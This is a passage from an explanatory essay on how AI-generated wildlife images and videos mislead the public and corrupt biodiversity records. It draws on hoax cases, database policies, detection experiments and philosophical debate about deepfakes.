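Generated wildlife clips appear among real ones on social media feeds. Evidence about them comes from zoologists who study examples, reporters who follow up hoaxes, and the people who run wildlife databases. Because no researcher controls who sees which clips, these observations can't isolate the effect of a clip as an experiment can, but they record consequences that no experiment has produced, such as a search team that moved because of a fake picture of a wolf.

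### Friendly tigers and frightened leopards

AI-made wildlife videos attract millions of views, according to *AI wildlife videos blur reality, raising conservation concerns in Bhutan* (2026), an article in The Star from the Bhutanese newspaper Kuensel. Its examples include a widely shared clip of a house cat chasing a leopard out of a backyard, as well as clips of bears on trampolines and people hugging tigers. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP have debunked scores of similar pictures and clips, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *'People Could Get Hurt'*.

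José Guerrero-Casado, a zoologist at the University of Córdoba in Spain, and four colleagues analysed AI-made wildlife imagery in the journal *Conservation Biology* in 2025. Much of their concern is about how it portrays animal behaviour. Gavilan's *AI Wildlife Images Could Harm Conservation, New Study Warns* describes their examples of predators protecting prey and of different species acting like close friends. One clip shows birds shielding their chicks from the rain, which viewers described as "true mother love". The researchers point out that in many bird species both parents care for the young, and in some neither does.

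They also worry that viewers will draw false conclusions about a whole species. Pictures of endangered animals looking healthy and plentiful could suggest that the species is safe. Clips of wild animals behaving like pets could increase demand for them, and clips of attacks could make people more afraid of predators and less willing to protect them. In The Wildlife Society's *Q&A*, Guerrero-Casado says that attack clips often imitate low-quality security footage, which makes them look more authentic. Poor picture quality presumably also hides errors that might reveal a fake.

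Another concern is whether people can still recognise species. Guerrero-Casado says that children often know African mammals better than the animals that live near them, so they have little knowledge to check a clip against. Some generated pictures combine features of completely different animals, and Gavilan notes that many commenters ask whether the pictures are real.

The analysis is qualitative, and the researchers did not measure what anyone believed before or after seeing a post. The comments are weak evidence of belief. Someone who asks whether a hybrid animal is real has not yet accepted it, and someone who writes "true mother love" may be enjoying the clip as they would a cartoon. People who comment are also unlikely to be typical of all viewers.

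The earlier experiments with pictures of primates and other animals give some support to the worry about pets but less to the worry about endangered species. None tested whether footage of attacks makes people overestimate the danger.

Some fakes also come with an invented source. In 2026 a picture of an orangutan cuddling a clouded leopard spread widely on Facebook, linked to a "Dr Amelia Toh-Ramirez" of the Danau Girang Field Centre, a research station in the Malaysian state of Sabah. *Viral 'orangutan cuddling leopard' image is AI-generated, says DGFC* (Miwil, 2026) reports that the centre said it had no such researcher, the picture was probably AI-generated, and the scene was biologically impossible. The false name could make the scene seem credible later, because a viewer who remembers a scientist and a real research station remembers details that usually come with a reliable source.

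### A wolf in Daejeon and a lioness in Djibouti

The best-documented consequence of a fake wildlife picture comes from South Korea. On 8 April 2026, a two-year-old wolf called Neukgu dug his way out of a zoo in Daejeon. Hours later, a 40-year-old man posted an AI-generated picture of the wolf trotting down a street. PetaPixel's *Man Arrested Over AI Image of Wolf That Escaped From Korean Zoo* (2026) reports that the picture caused the search team to move, appeared in a press briefing, and prompted an emergency text message to residents. An AFP report in The Star, *South Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf* (2026), says the city government and major media outlets also shared it.

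Police said the picture delayed the wolf's capture by up to nine days. That figure is an upper limit, because Neukgu was free for only nine days in all, so it assumes that searchers would otherwise have caught him almost at once. The Star's *Man nabbed for spreading AI image of escaped wolf* (2026) adds that a primary school closed and that hundreds of firefighters, police officers and troops joined the search. Both would probably have happened without the picture, because a wolf really was loose in the city.

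In November 2025, while Japan was dealing with deadly bear attacks, the northern town of Onagawa posted a warning based on a picture of a bear roaming a residential area at night. The town deleted the post after discovering that the picture was AI-generated, and apologised for any anxiety it had caused, according to The Star's *Town retracts latest post containing AI-generated bear* (2025). Daily Sabah's *Grappling with deadly bear attacks, Japan also fights fake AI images* describes generated clips of bears wrecking solar panels and snatching a pet dog, which experts thought were clearly fake but could easily mislead people when mixed with real footage.

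An AI-generated picture of a deadly snake caused alarm in Santa Ana, California (The Star, *AI image of deadly snake sent Santa Ana into panic*, 2026). The environmental news site Mongabay describes several cases from India in 2025. In Lucknow, several reported leopard sightings turned out to be made up. Fake photographs of a leopard frightened people in Bavdhan, Maharashtra, and the regional forestry department warned the public not to share such pictures. In Russia, police arrested the maker of a fake tiger-attack video, who faced a fine of up to 100,000 roubles (about $1,300).

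A fake video of a lioness briefly misled Houssein Rayaleh, who runs the conservation group Djibouti Nature and knows the local wildlife well. The video he received showed the lioness running in front of a vehicle on a road he knew. Lions are officially extinct in Djibouti, so he was excited and sent the video to the Cat Specialist Group of the IUCN, the international body that assesses how threatened species are. Urs Breitenmoser, the group's co-chair, saw that the lioness behaved strangely and that parts of her anatomy were wrong. By then, government officials had also asked Rayaleh whether the video was genuine.

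Rayaleh suspects that someone filmed a goat or a jackal on the road and used AI to turn it into a lion. If so, the road was real, and his familiarity with it may have made the video more convincing. He knew that Djibouti has no lions, which could have led him to dismiss the video but also made the sighting more exciting.

Emergency services can act on a picture that they think is only possibly real, so an official response is not a reliable sign that officials believed it. A town that receives a picture of a bear at night doesn't need to be sure that it is genuine before warning people, because ignoring a real bear is a much worse mistake than warning about a fake one. Onagawa's officials said that they had put informing residents first.

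Most of these cases also involved a false belief about a single event rather than about a species. The picture misled people in Daejeon about where one wolf was, but not about wolves in general. Such errors tend to end when somebody finds the animal or checks the location. The Djibouti video came closer to creating a false belief about nature, since it suggested lions had returned to a country where they no longer live.

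Bhutan's forest department responded to an AI-generated TikTok video that showed tigers in Bhutan calmly interacting with a researcher. It said that tigers are wild, territorial predators that do not naturally behave this way. Many Bhutanese communities live close to forests, and officials said the clip could give people, especially young viewers, a false sense of safety. They did not report that anyone had approached a tiger because of it.

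### The harms that conservationists predict

Many of the harms that worry conservationists are still predictions. Rayaleh fears that farmers who saw the lioness could turn on Djibouti's leopards, spotted hyenas and African golden wolves, which already come into conflict with farmers. Officials in India have warned that fake videos of animal attacks could provoke people to kill wildlife in revenge. Yadvendradev Jhala, a senior scientist with the Indian National Science Academy, says that such videos make conflict between people and animals seem worse without changing the conflict itself. Mongabay reports that it is unclear whether anyone has yet persecuted animals because of a fake video.

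Guerrero-Casado used an incident in January 2026 to illustrate the risk that AI-made clips may encourage people to approach dangerous animals. A snow leopard attacked a woman in the Xinjiang region of China after she tried to get closer for a photograph. There is no sign that she had watched any AI-made clips, and people were approaching wild animals with cameras long before such clips existed. Longreads notes that a smiling selfie that circulated after the attack was fake. Someone who saw it could remember the real attack with a false scene attached.

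Wildlife-trade specialists expect generated clips to increase demand for exotic pets. The earlier experiments make this plausible, but saying that an animal would make a good pet is very different from buying one, and nobody has yet linked purchases to generated clips.

Fake clips could also make people sceptical of real footage, and there is some anecdotal evidence of this. A camera trap (a motion-triggered camera) set up by the conservation group WWF filmed a tiger with five cubs, the first such footage from China. When WWF published it, people on social media asked whether AI had made it. Luke Hunter, who directs the big cats programme at the Wildlife Conservation Society, sees a possible benefit in such doubts, because fakes might lead people to check what they see more carefully. Asking whether a surprising video is real is sensible, but it becomes a problem if people reject real footage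 as readily as fakes.

### Storms, floods and an earthquake

AI-generated pictures of disasters can create false beliefs about an event, about nature, or both. AFP's fact-checkers debunked a picture of an elephant climbing a tree to escape flooding in Myanmar. One viewer might believe that this had happened in Myanmar, and another that elephants can climb trees.

When Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, AI-made clips of the storm spread on social media, including one of sharks in a hotel swimming pool. AFP found dozens of such clips, many with the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Jamaica's information minister, Dana Morris Dixon, said that many of the videos she received on WhatsApp were fake and urged people to rely on official channels. People could make decisions based on false footage of flooding or damage, but counting the clips can't establish whether anyone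 did.

That December, after a small earthquake in Lancashire, England, a picture that was probably AI-generated appeared to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains from crossing while staff inspected the bridge. It was undamaged, but the hoax delayed 32 trains. As in Onagawa, the decision to stop trains was reasonable whether or not anybody believed the picture.

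In Daejeon, Jamaica and Lancaster, a real event came first and made the fake more plausible. This order also matters for memory, because in Loftus's misinformation experiments the false information likewise followed a real event. Generated footage of the hurricane could alter what people who lived through it remember, such as how high the water rose in their street. Researchers could test this by comparing people's accounts with flood records, but no study seems to have done so.

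### How an oriole became a blackbird

AI tools have also put errors into the records scientists use to work out where animals live. Members of the public contribute many of these records. On iNaturalist, people post photographs of plants and animals, and other users help identify them. Birdwatchers send sightings to eBird, which stores photographs and recordings with the Macaulay Library, and many in Brazil use WikiAves.

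A photographer in central Brazil took a picture of an epaulet oriole, a common local bird that is mostly black with yellow on its shoulders, and asked an AI tool to improve it. The tool gave the bird features of a red-winged blackbird, a North American species that is also black but has red on its shoulders. The picture then appeared on iNaturalist as a red-winged blackbird. According to The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there*, nobody had ever recorded that species in that part of Brazil. Ryan writes in *The Creatures Born From Code* that the alteration was innocent and that iNaturalist hid the picture after the error came to light.

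Accounts differ on what the photographer typed. The Next Web reports a request to make the picture "look better", while Digital Camera World's *Wildlife photographers' "obsession" with image quality could be detrimental to birding research* gives the wording as "improve this photo". The first version is close to a prompt that researchers used when they reproduced the error, so some reports may have confused the researchers' prompt with the photographer's.

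Those researchers were Alexander Lees, an ecologist at Manchester Metropolitan University, and colleagues, including iNaturalist staff. They described the problem in a 2026 commentary in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*. eBird reproduces their two tests on its policy page. In the first, they asked Google's Gemini 3 for a photorealistic red-winged blackbird on a thin, lichen-covered branch, as if taken with a long lens from 100 metres away. The result was convincing, although the bird seemed to have fewer than the usual 12 tail feathers.

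For the second test, Lees and colleagues gave Gemini a genuine photograph of an epaulet oriole from the Macaulay Library with the prompt "make this look better". The result looked almost exactly like a red-winged blackbird, which belongs to a different genus. They expect that such a picture would fool both expert ornithologists and bird identification software, but they do not appear to have tested it on either.

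An AI tool can't recover detail that the camera never captured, so it fills the gap with detail that is plausible given the pictures it was trained on. This is probably why the oriole came to resemble a common North American bird. The alterations can also be much smaller. In another of eBird's examples, an enhancement tool removed the food from a grasshopper sparrow's bill, invented a new lower bill, and added a dark stripe beside the throat that many sparrows have but this species does not.

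Lees and colleagues found several hundred suspect images across iNaturalist, the Macaulay Library and WikiAves. Lees thinks enhanced photographs are much more common than wholly invented ones, but people have submitted both. In November 2025, a picture on a Scottish birding site appeared to show a willow tit at a bird feeder. The species is extremely rare in north-east Scotland, and Lees noticed that the bird's feet and beak were deformed. On iNaturalist, the mantis specialist Kris Anderson found a picture of what looked like a new species of dead-leaf mantis, supposedly from a forest in Malaysia, but its head, antennae and markings did not match any mantis he knew.

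Only about 1,400 of iNaturalist's more than 610 million images, or about one in 436,000, carry an AI flag, and roughly 600 of those are marked as fully generated. This count includes only the fakes that users noticed and reported, and users gained the tools to flag them only recently.

Even a correct count would be a poor measure of the damage, because errors matter far more in some records than in others. One altered picture of a robin among thousands of genuine ones from the same city would hardly affect a map of where robins live, but the Brazilian picture alone could have extended a species' map to another continent. Scientists use such records to see whether animals are moving as the climate warms, and a false sighting outside a species' known range looks the same as a real move.

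### Errors that nobody has to remember

The oriole case differs from the others because it could have led people to a false belief without any failure of memory. A reader who consulted a range map that included the Brazilian record could remember the map and its source correctly and still wrongly believe that red-winged blackbirds live in Brazil. Someone who doubts a wildlife clip can ordinarily look up the facts, but this is less protection if the reference material itself contains AI-made errors.

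The errors could also spread through software. Merlin, an app that identifies birds, is trained on the Macaulay Library's photographs, so mislabelled pictures could make it less accurate. Birdwatchers might then record the wrong species on the app's suggestion. Lees and colleagues warn about this effect on identification tools, but the reports of their commentary give no example of it happening.

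The photographer's own memory may be at risk too. Someone who sees an oriole, edits the photograph and then looks mostly at the edited version goes through much the same sequence as participants in Pataranutaporn's experiment, who saw genuine pictures before altered ones. If the edit added red shoulders, the photographer might come to remember them. No one has tested this with birdwatchers, but they would make good participants because the original file would show what the bird looked like.

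Some eBird contributors use AI to generate a picture of what they believe they saw. eBird forbids this and recommends a written description or a sketch made at the time. A sketch shows only what the observer noticed, but an image generator also fills in details they didn't notice. The observer could easily mistake those details for their own observations later.

### The databases' rules

eBird allows contributors to crop a photograph, adjust its exposure and colour, and sharpen it moderately. It does not allow them to remove a branch in front of the bird, replace the sky, or use AI "enhance" tools to reconstruct detail. The rules for video and sound are similar, and for sound recordings they forbid noise reduction of any kind, because it can erase the features that identify a call. eBird would rather have a blurred photograph than one that someone has artificially clarified. iNaturalist also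 requires pictures to show the actual animal accurately, and users can vote on whether they do, according to iNaturalist.

| | Wholly or mostly AI-generated | Genuine but edited too much |
|---|---|---|
| eBird and Macaulay Library | Tagged "Artificial" and visible only to the contributor and staff | Tagged "Over-edited" but still public |
| iNaturalist | Hidden, with the sighting downgraded to "casual" | Sighting downgraded to "casual" |

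eBird also uses the "Artificial" tag for real photographs that no longer show the animal reliably, so the altered grasshopper sparrow would receive it. Contributors who correct a single mistake face no further consequences, but repeated violations can lead eBird to hide all of a person's records. On iNaturalist, the "casual" grade keeps a sighting out of research databases. Users apply the flag themselves, and iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image* asks them to leave a civil comment explaining why such content is not acceptable evidence.

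These rules work only if somebody notices the alteration. eBird admits that curators could find the changes to the sparrow very hard to detect. A contributor to an iNaturalist forum thread, *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, argues that many users rely on earlier identifications instead of checking each picture closely. A plausible fake could then gather enough agreement to become "Research Grade", the standard scientists look for. The argument is reasonable, but it does not show how often this happens.

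Experts have caught the known fakes partly because they were surprising. Specialists look closely at a willow tit in north-east Scotland or an unknown mantis. In the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*, a report from The Guardian, Lees says that nobody will believe in a toucan in Siberia. An altered photograph of a common bird in an ordinary place gets much less attention. It would also do less harm to a range map, though it could still mislead someone studying plumage.

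Such errors can last a long time. In the early 1700s the London chemist James Petiver described a butterfly that a friend had given him, with a blue moon on each yellow wing. Carl Linnaeus, the founder of modern biological classification, accepted it as a species in 1763. The Danish entomologist Johann Christian Fabricius later noticed that someone had painted the moons on an ordinary brimstone. He could tell because the specimen still existed. A generated mantis exists only as a picture, so there is no specimen to check. Breitenmoser now thinks that a camera-trap photograph may not be enough to prove that a species has returned to a country.

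### The false beliefs that nobody reports

The known cases are a biased sample because a fake is recorded only when somebody detects it, and the most convincing fakes are the least likely to be detected. Incidents that involve the police or a forestry department are also more likely to make the news. A fake picture of an escaped wolf can send a search team to the wrong place, but someone who comes to believe that leopards are afraid of house cats has no reason to call anyone. The false beliefs about nature that could last longest may therefore be the least documented.

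View counts do not show how many people a clip misled, or for how long. A million views could include people who scrolled past after a second, people who watched several times, and people who knew the clip was fake and shared it as a joke. A comment from someone who was fooled shows only what they believed when they wrote it, and they might read a correction an hour later. To measure how many people were misled and how long the belief lasted, researchers would have to question a representative sample of viewers, then question them again weeks later.

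## Whether false footage shifts what whole populations believe

Film-makers staged animal behaviour for mass audiences long before software could generate such footage. If false footage can change what a whole population believes about nature, some of those films should have done so. The best-known possible example is a Disney film about the Arctic.

### Lemmings on a turntable

The 1958 film *White Wilderness* shows lemmings, small rodents of the far north, swarming across the tundra and leaping off a cliff into the sea. Lemmings do not commit mass suicide. They disperse when they run out of food, and some drown trying to cross water.

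Brian Vallee, a producer at the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, investigated the scene in the early 1980s. According to Woodford's *Lemming Suicide Myth* (2003), the crew filmed in landlocked Alberta and used a river as the "sea". They bought lemmings from Inuit children in Manitoba, ran a few dozen on a snow-covered turntable, and framed the shots tightly so that the animals looked like a horde. Woodford writes that the crew threw the lemmings off a cliff, but according to the Toledo Blade's *Scientists blame Disney hoax on lemmings mythical stature* (2003), they herded the animals off a river bank. A Disney spokeswoman told the newspaper that the company had been unable to determine exactly what the crew did.

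The evidence that the film changed people's beliefs is anecdotal. Woodford invites readers to ask a few people, and quotes the zoologist Gordon Jarrell, who is often asked, "Do they really kill themselves?" Someone who asks that has heard the story but may not believe it. No survey seems to have measured the belief before 1958, or compared people who had seen the film with people who hadn't.

The film did not start the story either. Today I Found Out's *Lemmings Don't Commit Mass Suicide* traces it to a 1954 magazine article and a 1955 comic by Carl Barks. The film's narrator calls it one of the "persistent tales of the Arctic" and, according to The Vintage News (2022), tells the audience that the lemmings do not mean to die. If the film did spread the myth, viewers remembered the falling animals but forgot the narrator's qualification, as one would expect if people remember gist longer than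 detail. But many of them could have picked up the cruder version elsewhere.

### Mermaids and a giant shark

In May 2012 the American channel Animal Planet broadcast *Mermaids: The Body Found*, fiction made to look like a documentary, with computer-generated mermaids. Soon afterwards NOAA, the US government's ocean and weather agency, published a page stating that no evidence of "aquatic humanoids" had ever been found. The Register's *US federal boffins insist that mermaids DON'T exist* (2012) attributed the page to a "tidal wave" of callers. But The Standard's *No evidence of mermaids, says US government* reported that the agency's spokeswoman had told the BBC that at least two people had written in.

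Animal Planet's sister channel, Discovery, opened its annual Shark Week in August 2013 with a similar programme about the megalodon, a giant shark that died out more than two million years ago. Actors played marine biologists searching for a surviving megalodon off South Africa, and the programme presented faked footage of a sinking fishing boat as evidence. Time reports that 4.8 million people watched. A brief notice at the end said that "certain events and characters" had been dramatised, but also that sightings continued "to this day".

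Discovery then polled its viewers online. Time reported that 79% believed the megalodon was still alive and 27% thought it extinct, which adds up to 106%. Even if the percentages were correct, the poll would show little, because viewers chose whether to answer and nobody had asked them the same question before the programme. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley (2013) dismissed it at once in *Bogus poll on bogus shark documentary*. But the biologist Christie Wilcox, in Discover's *Shark Week Jumps the Shark*, took it to mean that over 70% of the viewing public had been fooled, and a peer-reviewed paper, *A content analysis of 32 years of Shark Week documentaries*, later repeated the 79% figure.

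Better figures came almost a decade later, when Dawson, Brewer and Cuddy surveyed about 1,000 Americans in 2021 and another 1,000 in 2022 (*Cryptid Communication*, 2024). In the first survey, 33% agreed that mermaids are real, and in the second, 45% said that the megalodon may currently exist. These numbers probably overstate sincere belief. In the 2021 survey, 46% also said that Bigfoot is real, but a YouGov poll from the same year found only 24%. Some people also give joke answers to such questions. In a New Zealand survey described in Massey University's *Conspiracy theories*, nearly three quarters of those who endorsed contradictory conspiracy theories showed signs of answering insincerely.

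An experiment within the surveys gives better evidence about the programmes than the survey totals do. Dawson and colleagues randomly assigned some people to see a promotional picture beside the questions, such as the computer-generated mermaids with the Animal Planet logo. The mermaid picture multiplied the odds of a more believing answer about mermaids by about 1.4. A Shark Week title card multiplied the odds of saying that the megalodon may exist by about 1.6, which would raise the share of a group giving that answer from 42% to roughly 54%.

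A synthetic picture of an animal, or a title card for a fake documentary, can change whether people say the animal exists. The effect may come partly from the channels' logos, since the researchers did not test the pictures without them. People answered while looking at the picture, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted until the next day. People who often watched documentaries or reality shows on paranormal topics were more likely to believe in mermaids, but no more likely to believe in a living megalodon. The link with mermaids may arise because people who already believe in them choose to watch such shows.

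### The fish that nobody rushed to buy

Researchers have properly tested one popular claim about an animal film's influence, and the evidence mostly did not support it. After Pixar released *Finding Nemo* in 2003, news outlets around the world reported that children were demanding pet clownfish. Before the sequel, *Finding Dory*, came out in 2016, conservationists warned of similar demand for Dory's species, the blue tang, which traders catch in the wild.

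Veríssimo, Anderson and Tlusty (2019), in *Did the movie Finding Dory increase demand for blue tang fish?*, estimated what would have happened without the film. They used similar aquarium fish for comparison, reasoning that anything affecting the hobby in general would affect those species too, while the film would affect only the blue tang.

| Outcome | Actual level compared with prediction | 90% credible interval |
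|---|---|---|
| Google searches for the species, one week after release | 2.1 times | 0.7 to 4.6 |
| Imports by a large US wholesaler, one month after | 0.8 times | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| Visits to 20 US aquariums, one month after | 1.0 times | 0.9 to 1.1 |

The prediction for aquarium visits came from attendance in earlier years. Searches returned to normal within about two months. The import estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 40% rise, but it gives no sign of the surge the press had predicted.

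The researchers measured searches and purchases, not beliefs, and viewers know that a talking fish is a cartoon. Still, the study is a reason not to infer influence from audience size. It also describes a false belief that spread widely without fake footage. Journalists relied on anecdotes to report a rush for clownfish. Scientists cited the journalists, later papers cited the scientists, and several places in the Pacific restricted fishing for the aquarium trade as a result.

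### From one clip to a shared belief

A generated clip leaves a lasting false belief only if a person sees it, fails to notice that it is fake, accepts what it implies about the animal, and still accepts that weeks later. Seeing similar clips makes a lasting false belief more likely, and a correction that reaches and persuades the person ends it. Researchers have studied the earlier steps far more than the later ones.

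The most direct evidence on whether people notice synthetic footage comes from *Sure Enough to Share?* by Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026). In November 2025 they showed 973 American adults short, silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants judged 18 clips each and were right 62.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did worst on environmental scenes, which included wildfires and endangered animals.

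| Share of clips judged correctly | AI-generated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 64% | 68% |
| Health | 67% | 61% |
| Environment | 54% | 61% |

People took 46% of the generated environmental clips for real footage, and 39% of the real ones for AI. These rates depend on which clips were used, since the researchers dropped those that looked plainly artificial and ran a pilot test to choose clips of suitable difficulty. The study also had only seven generated clips of the environment.

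A smaller experiment found even more confusion about nature, but in this one people doubted real footage. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to judge whether 36 clips were real or AI-generated. Participants were right 60% of the time overall, but only about 48% of the time for real footage of natural environments, which is close to what guessing would produce. Sarfraz and colleagues suggest that AI tends to produce pristine landscapes, which could lead people to suspect any landscape that looks pristine.

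Participants spotted 79% of the videos that started from a still image, but only 43% of those generated from a written description. The researchers used different software for the two kinds. They made the videos from written descriptions with Veo 3, Google's leading video generator at the time. The gap may exist only because Veo 3 was better, so animated photographs of real animals may not be easier to spot.

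Other recent studies report higher scores on easier tasks. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people were right about 75% of the time, but many of the fakes came from older programs or had an obvious artificial style. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 people saw a real clip and a synthetic one in succession and reliably picked out the synthetic one, but social media feeds seldom offer such a comparison.

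All these participants knew that some of the clips were fake and had been asked to find them. Someone scrolling through animal videos without that instruction probably notices less. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the gaze of 40 people and found that it did not differ between real and generated videos. Where people looked depended on whether they believed the video was real.

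People are also poor judges of their own ability to spot fakes. The least accurate quarter of Xue's participants got 45% right but had expected to get 59%. Overconfident participants were also more willing to share clips they believed were real. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that viewers who share a fake may be among those least likely to check it.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a million people watch the clip of the leopard and the dog, and 46% think it is real, as Xue's participants did with generated environmental clips. If 20% of those 460,000 people then conclude for the first time that leopards are gentle with dogs, the clip has given 92,000 people a false belief. The audience size and the 20% are invented.

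Now let *r* be the share who would still hold the belief a month later if nobody corrected it, and *c* the share who see a correction. Assume that a correction persuades half of those who see it. The number of people left with the belief is then

1,000,000 × 0.46 × 0.20 × *r* × (1 − 0.5*c*)

| | 5% see a correction | 50% see a correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% would keep the belief | 8,970 | 6,900 |
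| 50% would keep the belief | 44,850 | 34,500 |

With these numbers, retention affects the result much more than the reach of the correction does. Raising retention from 10% to 50% multiplies the result by five, while showing the correction to ten times as many people lowers it by less than a quarter. If every correction worked, the same increase in reach would lower the result by nearly half.

Even the largest figure in the table is less than 0.1% of a country with 50 million adults. An ordinary survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could not detect the effect of one clip. Fifty clips with the same message, each reaching a different million people, would leave between 0.7% and 4.5% of the country with the belief. If the same million people watched all fifty, at most 2% of the country would hold the belief, though repetition might make those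 people more confident in it.

No study appears to have measured how many people draw a general conclusion from a generated wildlife clip, how many still hold it a month later, or how many ever see a correction. The formula also treats the steps as independent, but the people most inclined to believe a clip may be the least likely to see a correction, which would make the totals higher.

### The same mistake in many heads

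A population can contain many mistaken people and still be right on average. Suppose a thousand people estimate how high the water rose in a flood after each has seen a different fake picture of it. Some pictures exaggerate the depth and others understate it, so the errors largely cancel in the average. If they have all seen the same exaggerated picture, their errors are in the same direction and averaging does not help.

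If everyone shares a bias *b*, and individual errors vary around it independently with variance σ², the expected squared error of the average of *n* people's estimates is *b*² + σ²/*n*. Adding more people shrinks the second term but not the first.

Different fakes can share a bias. People who make clips for attention copy what has already been popular, so a hundred separate videos may all show predators befriending their prey. Generators can also be biased, as when an AI tool turned a Brazilian oriole into a common North American blackbird. But clips of leopards attacking people circulate too, and a population that sees both friendly and violent clips might have a reasonable view of leopards on average, although a friendly clip could still lead an individual to approach one.

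People can make the same visual error without a fake to copy. Deepasri Prasad and Wilma Bainbridge (2022) tested this in *The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories Across People*. (The name refers to a widespread false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.) They showed 100 adults the correct version and two altered versions of 40 well-known logos and characters, and asked which was correct. For seven of the 40, people tended to choose the same wrong version. For example, they chose the man from the board game Monopoly with a monocle, and Pikachu, a yellow cartoon creature from Pokémon, with a black tip on its tail, though the real characters have neither.

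When other participants drew the pictures from memory, many made the same mistakes without prompting. Prasad and Bainbridge also searched for the pictures online, and exposure to wrong versions did not seem to explain the errors in general. Expectations did not explain all of the errors either. People might expect a rich old man to wear a monocle, but they also remembered a horn of plenty behind the fruit in the logo of the clothing brand Fruit of the Loom, although they see fruit on plates far more often.

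These errors are about the details of man-made designs, and nobody seems to have run the same test with wild animals. Still, the result means that a widely shared mistake about an animal's appearance would not prove that a fake had caused it. It also suggests that a fake could spread easily if it matched an error people were already inclined to make, since it would look right to them.

### Doubt about real footage

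Generated video could also do harm by making people distrust genuine video. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab tested this with 100 people in *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026). One group first watched AI-generated videos, while the other watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched another set of videos, all made by people. The first group reported more doubt about whether these later videos were authentic, and less confidence in its own judgements, even though the researchers had clearly told it that the opening videos were AI-generated.

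Honest labels did not prevent the doubt, which is troubling for anyone who hopes labelling will solve the problem. But every video in the second part was authentic, so any increase in suspicion would look like a mistake. If some had been fake, the same suspicion might have helped people catch them. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people became more sceptical of all images or began to get better at telling real ones from fakes. The doubts were also self-reported and may have faded soon after the session.

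The 48% result in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues suggests the same for footage of nature, since people rejected about half of the real clips. But they had been told to look for fakes, and viewers at home may never wonder whether a clip is fake. Some people do wonder without being prompted, at least about surprising footage, as happened with the Chinese tiger with five cubs.

### The dispute over how much this matters

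Philosophers who worry about deepfakes are often less concerned with the people a fake deceives than with how fakes affect the value of video as evidence. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Regina Rini argues that recordings support the trust people place in one another's word. They can settle disagreements about what happened, and they encourage people to tell the truth because someone might have been filming. If convincing fakes become common, recordings become less effective at both.

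Rini was writing mainly about public life, but naturalists rely on recordings in the same way. A birdwatcher who reports a rare species expects others to ask for a photograph, which discourages careless claims. Breitenmoser now suspects that camera-trap pictures can no longer confirm sightings of animals thought to be extinct in a country. If photographs can't confirm sightings, it becomes harder to dismiss careless claims or prove true ones.

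Don Fallis (2021) argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* that a video carries information about an event to the extent that it makes the event more probable. On his account, a video carries less information the more often people can produce one like it when the event has not happened.

A made-up example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose a naturalist thinks there is a 1% chance that lions survive in some valley, and then receives a video of one. If such a video is 100 times more likely to appear when lions are there than when they are not, the chance rises to about 50%. If fakes have made it only five times more likely, the chance rises to about 5%, and the naturalist would be right to doubt the video even if it is genuine. On this view, some of the doubt among Wolf's participants was a reasonable response to a world with more fakes, and the harm is that people will fail to learn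 some true things.

Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023) thinks such fears go too far. In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* he points out that people have manipulated photographs since photography began, without destroying trust in it. He argues that this trust has always depended on social norms about how people make, share and vouch for recordings, and that many proposed solutions focus too much on technology. He sees the problems that deepfakes do cause as part of a wider problem of how societies organise knowledge.

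The history of nature films supports him up to a point. Disney faked a mass suicide of lemmings with a turntable and clever framing, and people still trust wildlife documentaries. A camera-trap picture from a conservation group with a known method keeps its value even if strangers post fake tigers, and the rules at eBird and iNaturalist are the kind of norms he has in mind. But Disney and Discovery were established sources, which such norms are supposed to keep honest. Nobody exposed the lemming scene on television for about 25 years, and the Toledo Blade reported in 2003 that the myth still had a huge following. A feed of clips from unknown accounts has weaker norms than either company had.

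The other main sceptical argument is that low demand limits the influence of misinformation. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023) respond to predictions that generative AI will make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to individuals. They argue that misinformation was already plentiful and cheap to produce, but that most people see little of it, and the minority who seek it out can already find plenty. They also argue that better quality would add little, because a real photograph with a false caption already works well enough.

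The experiments in which deepfakes did no better than text are consistent with this last point. The argument about demand is harder to apply to animals. Someone who shares an invented political scandal usually dislikes the politician, but people can enjoy a clip of a leopard lying beside a dog without wanting misinformation about leopards. Viewers also have fewer convictions and less knowledge about wildlife than about politics to help them resist misinformation. And the three researchers were writing in 2023, before anyone could produce a realistic wildlife scene by typing a sentence. They could fairly reply that attention is still limited, so each generated clip mostly displaces something else, which may have been another cute animal video that was no more accurate.

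Nobody has yet shown that a population's beliefs about nature have shifted, but this is weak evidence of safety because nobody has looked with a method that could detect a shift of one or two percentage points. The blue tang study offers a model. Researchers could ask large, representative samples every year whether leopards are dangerous to dogs, and ask similar questions about predators that rarely appear in generated clips. If beliefs about leopards became less accurate while beliefs about the other predators did not change, the clips would be a plausible cause.

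## Corrections and warnings about fake footage

People who learn that a video is fake usually believe it less, but many still let it affect their judgements. Most experiments on this continued-influence effect use written stories about accidents and crimes, and a few recent ones use deepfakes. None seems to have used a generated wildlife clip.

### The warehouse fire

The standard demonstration is a story about a fire in a stationery warehouse, which Johnson and Seifert used in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993) and described more fully in 1994. In the 1993 paper, 61 students read 13 short messages about the investigation. The fire captain suspected a short circuit in a closet, and the fifth message mentioned reports that the closet had held oil paint and gas cylinders. The next messages described oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, all of which paint and gas would explain.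 Some students then read in the eleventh message that the closet had been empty before the fire.

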